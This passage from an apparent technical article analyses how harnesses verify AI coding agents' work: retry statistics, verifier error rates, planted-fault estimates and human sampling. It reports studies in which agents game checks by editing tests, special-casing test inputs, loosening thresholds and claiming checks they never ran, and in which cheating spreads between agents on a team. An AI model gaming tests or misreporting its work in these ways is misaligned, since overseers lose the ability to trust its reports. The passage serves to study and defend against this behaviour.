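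The agents passed 62.7 percent of first stages, but only 28.5 percent of the complete features worked at the end. For the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 83.6 and 49.3 percent. Agents got a stage's new behaviour right 70.2 percent of the time when the previous stage had passed, and 22.6 percent of the time when it had failed. Some of that difference probably comes from hard tasks and weak agents, which produce failures at every stage. But Wang and colleagues also traced the causes and found an inherited defect in 72.9 percent of the later stages that failed.

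Later work can also expose earlier faults. An agent testing a moving ledge has to land the character on it, and may then discover that the character falls through. Suppose the agent finds and repairs a share d of the faults that the first check missed. With e = 0.3, the chance that an accepted feature stays faulty falls from 17.4 percent to 17.4 × (1 − d) percent. If d is one half, the chance that all 20 features are correct rises from 2 to 16 percent.

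The agents in FeatureArc fell far short of that. In 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent did not notice the earlier error. If d were 0.05, the chance of 20 correct features would be about 3 percent.

### Trying again until something passes

A harness can discard a rejected feature and have the agent build it again from scratch. The table shows what happens with e = 0.3 if every attempt is independent and has the same chance of being correct:

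| Attempts allowed | Feature accepted | Accepted and correct | Accepted and faulty | Correct, given that it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 57.0% | 12.0% | 83% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 74.7% | 15.7% | 83% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 82.4% | 17.3% | 83% |

Retrying delivers more correct features, but also more faulty ones. The last column doesn't change because every attempt faces the same check. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, showed that an imperfect check therefore limits accuracy however much computing a team uses. With five attempts per feature, the agent has a 94 percent chance of finishing all 20 features, but still only about a 2 percent chance that all of them are correct. Faulty features that pass the check are also harder to notice than missing ones, because they look finished.

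Because some tasks are harder than others, an answer that passes the tests only after failed attempts is less likely to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures measured for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on short programming problems. Llama has an 87 percent chance per attempt of solving an easy problem and a 13 percent chance of solving a hard one, and 58 percent of the problems are easy. The tests accept every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. Under these assumptions, an answer that passes on the first attempt is correct 84 percent of the time. This falls to 58 percent on the second attempt and 42 percent on the third, because by then nearly all the problems left are hard. If Llama retries until every problem has a passing answer, 72 percent of the answers are correct.

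A harness should therefore limit the number of attempts and treat a late pass with suspicion. When a false pass did four times as much harm as a correct answer did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) later extended this result to other kinds of check. It derived the same ceiling and tested a more detailed version of the formula on mathematics, science questions, code and software agents. On one set of mathematics problems, a small model's repeated attempts included a correct answer 98 percent of the time, but the most common answer was correct only about 43 percent of the time.

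Adding judges doesn't always make a pass more reliable. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Iyengar shows that a majority vote makes passes less reliable whenever it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. For example, a pass from a panel that accepts 95 percent of right answers and 35 percent of wrong ones is less reliable than a pass from a single judge that accepts 90 percent and 30 percent.

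A retry can also replace correct work with faulty work. Suppose a checker rejects N pieces of work and is right about a share π of them. If a share R of the faulty pieces come out correct on the second attempt, and a share D of the correct pieces come out faulty, the number of correct pieces changes by

N[πR − (1 − π)D]

The net effect of retrying flagged work is negative if the checker raises many false alarms or the builder rarely fixes the fault. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested several retry policies on 1,319 questions, and none did significantly better than keeping the first answers.

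Rerunning a flaky check on the same piece of work and accepting any pass lets more faulty work through. If a faulty feature passes with probability 0.3 on each run, a harness that allows three runs will accept 1 − 0.7³ = 66 percent of faulty features, and the chance that an accepted feature is correct falls from 83 to 70 percent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that such a harness selects work that passed by luck. It recommends recording every attempt and adding a third verdict, "indeterminate", for cases where the check may not have run properly on the intended version.

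### Builders that adapt to the check

Builders usually read why the check failed and edit the work rather than start again. An edit that removes the cause of the failure raises c, while one that changes only what the check can detect raises e. Suppose a test makes the character jump from one particular ledge, and the builder adds a special rule for that ledge. The test then passes, but the character still falls through all the other ledges. If such edits raise e from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance that an accepted feature is correct falls from 83 to 70 percent, and the chance that all 20 are correct falls to about 0.1 percent.

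*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents cheat to pass tests. The researchers altered the tests in standard coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions, and to stop and report any test that was wrong. A solution that followed the instructions could not pass the altered tests, so every pass counted as cheating.

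When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of tasks in existing software projects but on 2.9 percent of short, self-contained problems. Letting agents see test failures and resubmit raised their average success rate on the original project tasks from 80 to 83 percent, but it also raised their average cheating rate on versions with contradictory tests from 33 to 38 percent. The models date from 2025, and most real tests can be passed honestly, so these rates don't predict how often current agents cheat in ordinary work.

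### When the builder can alter the check

A check that the builder can alter may stop measuring anything. If every feature passes, correct or not, s and e are both 1 and the formula gives c, so an accepted feature is no more likely to be correct than an unchecked one.

In visual work, a builder can save a faulty screenshot as the new reference image or raise the number of pixels that may differ. It can write code that behaves correctly only during a test. It can also say it looked at the page when it didn't. No published study seems to have measured how often agents replace reference images, but there is evidence of the other behaviors.

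In ImpossibleBench, models often wrote code only to pass the tests, and they also often edited the tests themselves. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Protecting the test files would therefore stop some models much more effectively than others.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found useless thresholds in tests that agents wrote for physics simulations. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement its program was supposed to calculate, so a program that reported no movement would have passed. Luna's program passed the agent's own tests but failed all six independent checks. In another case, an agent revised its tests until they passed and left the faulty program unchanged. These may have been honest mistakes, but a harness that relies on the agent's tests can't distinguish them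 from deliberate cheating.

An agent's claim that it checked its work also needs evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that only 6 to 14 percent of agents' editing turns were followed by a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run. If a builder reports that it tested every change, the harness should look for those tests in the record.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Large projects often use several builder agents that read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens in such teams when one agent succeeds at reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running on gpt-5.6-luna.

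Each agent received a programming problem from ImpossibleBench in which one test expected the wrong value. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. In most team experiments, agents could also read a file with their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The results for gpt-5.6-luna come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little:

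| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. A rejected cheat shows other agents a method that gets past the faulty test, and an accepted one also suggests that the method is allowed.

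One sentence about what would be accepted greatly increased cheating. When agents working alone were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that saw an empty team record and no such sentence.

Cheating could also carry over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent.

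Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every problem had a test that no honest solution could pass. The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5. One experiment therefore can't establish which models are safe.

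In a team of builders and checkers, one false pass can therefore raise e for many later features. The checker should examine work before other builders can see it. It should also keep rejected work out of the shared record, which is a reasonable precaution, though Vaid didn't test it. Each new feature should start in a fresh conversation.

Checkers should also be able to warn builders directly and early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they got no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Once a cheat in the record was labelled as accepted, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning.

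A separate checker should form its own opinion before it learns the test results. Hu and colleagues found that most checkers accepted more cheats when they knew the tests had passed. They also found that separate review blocked most cheats but rejected some sound work.

### Fixing and protecting the checks

If a team writes its checks before the builder starts, the builder can't fit them to its output. Sion and April's experiment showed that tests based on the specification alone can still catch most faults. Writing the checks first would also expose the agent that revised its tests instead of its program.

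A fixed check can be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 defects in a set of checks. Of these, 24 caused the checks to reject correct work and two caused them to accept faulty work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. A builder therefore needs a way to object to a check, but somebody else should decide whether to change it. *VerifierBench* (2026) links every verdict to the version of the checker that gave it. The harness can use such a record to find which features to check again after the checker changes.

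Zhong and colleagues compared ways of protecting tests. Hiding them reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents solved fewer of the original tasks. Making them read-only prevented edits and restored the lost performance, though agents could still write code that treated the test inputs specially. A harness can combine the two by giving the builder some read-only tests and using hidden ones to decide whether to accept the work.

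Agents also need an alternative to cheating when they can't complete a task as specified. Letting them stop and ask a person for help cut GPT-5's cheating rate on project tasks with contradictory tests from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but changed Claude Opus 4.1's much less. On short problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 percent, but o3 still cheated on a third of the problems.

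### Measuring a checker with planted faults

An agent can't learn e from its own results, because it doesn't know which of its passes were false. As with a judge of screenshots, it can estimate e by planting faults in copies of features that people have confirmed to be correct.

Suppose the agent makes 40 copies with one fault each, and 6 of them pass. The estimate of e is 6/40, or 15 percent. A sample this small leaves a lot of uncertainty, which the Wilson interval can express. For an observed share p in n trials, its limits are

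[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.15 and n = 40, the interval runs from 7 to 29 percent. The consequences for the game, again with c = 0.6 and s = 0.95, are:

| Value of e | Accepted feature is correct | All 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (lower limit) | 95% | 38% |
| 15% (estimate) | 90% | 14% |
| 29% (upper limit) | 83% | 2% |

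A test with 40 planted faults is too small to show whether the finished game is fairly likely to be faultless or almost certain to have a fault. With 400 planted faults and 60 false passes, the interval for e, the share of faults the checker passes, would shrink to 12–19 percent, and the chance that all 20 features are correct would be between 8 and 20 percent. Even if the checker caught all 40 faults in the smaller test, e could still be about 7 percent.

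The interval accounts only for chance, and the planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones. The agent should model them on mistakes people have found in its earlier work, and someone other than the builder should choose them. They should also be typical of the current kind of task, because an estimate of e from one kind of task could be badly wrong for another. AI monitors in ImpossibleBench detected 86 to 89 percent of cheats on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on larger projects. If the agent improves its checker after seeing which faults the checker missed, it needs a new set of faults to measure the improvement.

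Measuring s requires testing the checker on correct work, including correct solutions in unusual forms. *VerifierBench* uses faulty cases to expose a checker that accepts everything, correct cases to expose one that rejects everything, and valid variations to expose one that accepts only the expected solution. In one example, a generated checker rejected a valid solution because the solution looked up a customer's dispute history, an action missing from the checker's list of permitted actions. The checker's tests had never included a complete valid solution.

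### Replays and saved evidence

Replaying old checks after each new feature catches earlier features that have since broken. In FeatureArc, however, such damage was rare, affecting only 3.3 percent of features whose new behaviour worked. Faults left over from an earlier stage were more common, and a check that missed one the first time will miss it again when replayed. The agents' own tests rarely covered earlier stages. The harness should therefore periodically have a fresh checker write new tests for old features.

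Saved evidence lets somebody else question a verdict. For each verdict, the harness should keep the version of the game, the version of the check, the number of attempts, the inputs, and any screenshots or recordings. It can then compare the builder's claims with the record. Wang and colleagues did this when agents dismissed a failed test as unrelated to their work. They sorted these claims into those supported by a test of the original code, those nobody had verified, and those the record contradicted. The case for detailed records rests mostly on reasoning, since none of these studies measured how many faults such records prevent.

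### What people inspect

A person can review some of the finished work, but people tend to inspect whatever is easiest to read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, many read its plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They often took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries or lists of changes for anything odd. Some trusted the agent most on work they knew little about, such as code that used an unfamiliar library.

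Others were much stricter. One developer reported reading "every single line" because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. But each correction by the agent could require another full review, because the agent might also have changed something else. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. People who return to a whole night of an agent's work may well inspect a smaller share of it.

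Plans, summaries and test results all come from the builder or from checks it may have influenced, so it is better to try out a random sample of the accepted features. Vaid used a similar procedure to find cheats an automatic detector had missed. AI models read every submission the detector had flagged and a random 10 percent of the others, without knowing which experimental group each came from.

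For the game, a human reviewer could examine every feature that passed late or with an uncertain verdict, then draw a random sample from the rest. If 3 of 20 features are faulty, a sample of 5 has a 60 percent chance of including at least one. If only one is faulty, the chance is 25 percent. A fault in the sample is a reason to inspect the other features too. The harness should draw the sample after the builder has finished, so that the builder can't know which features the reviewer will check. The reviewer should play those features before reading the builder's account of them.
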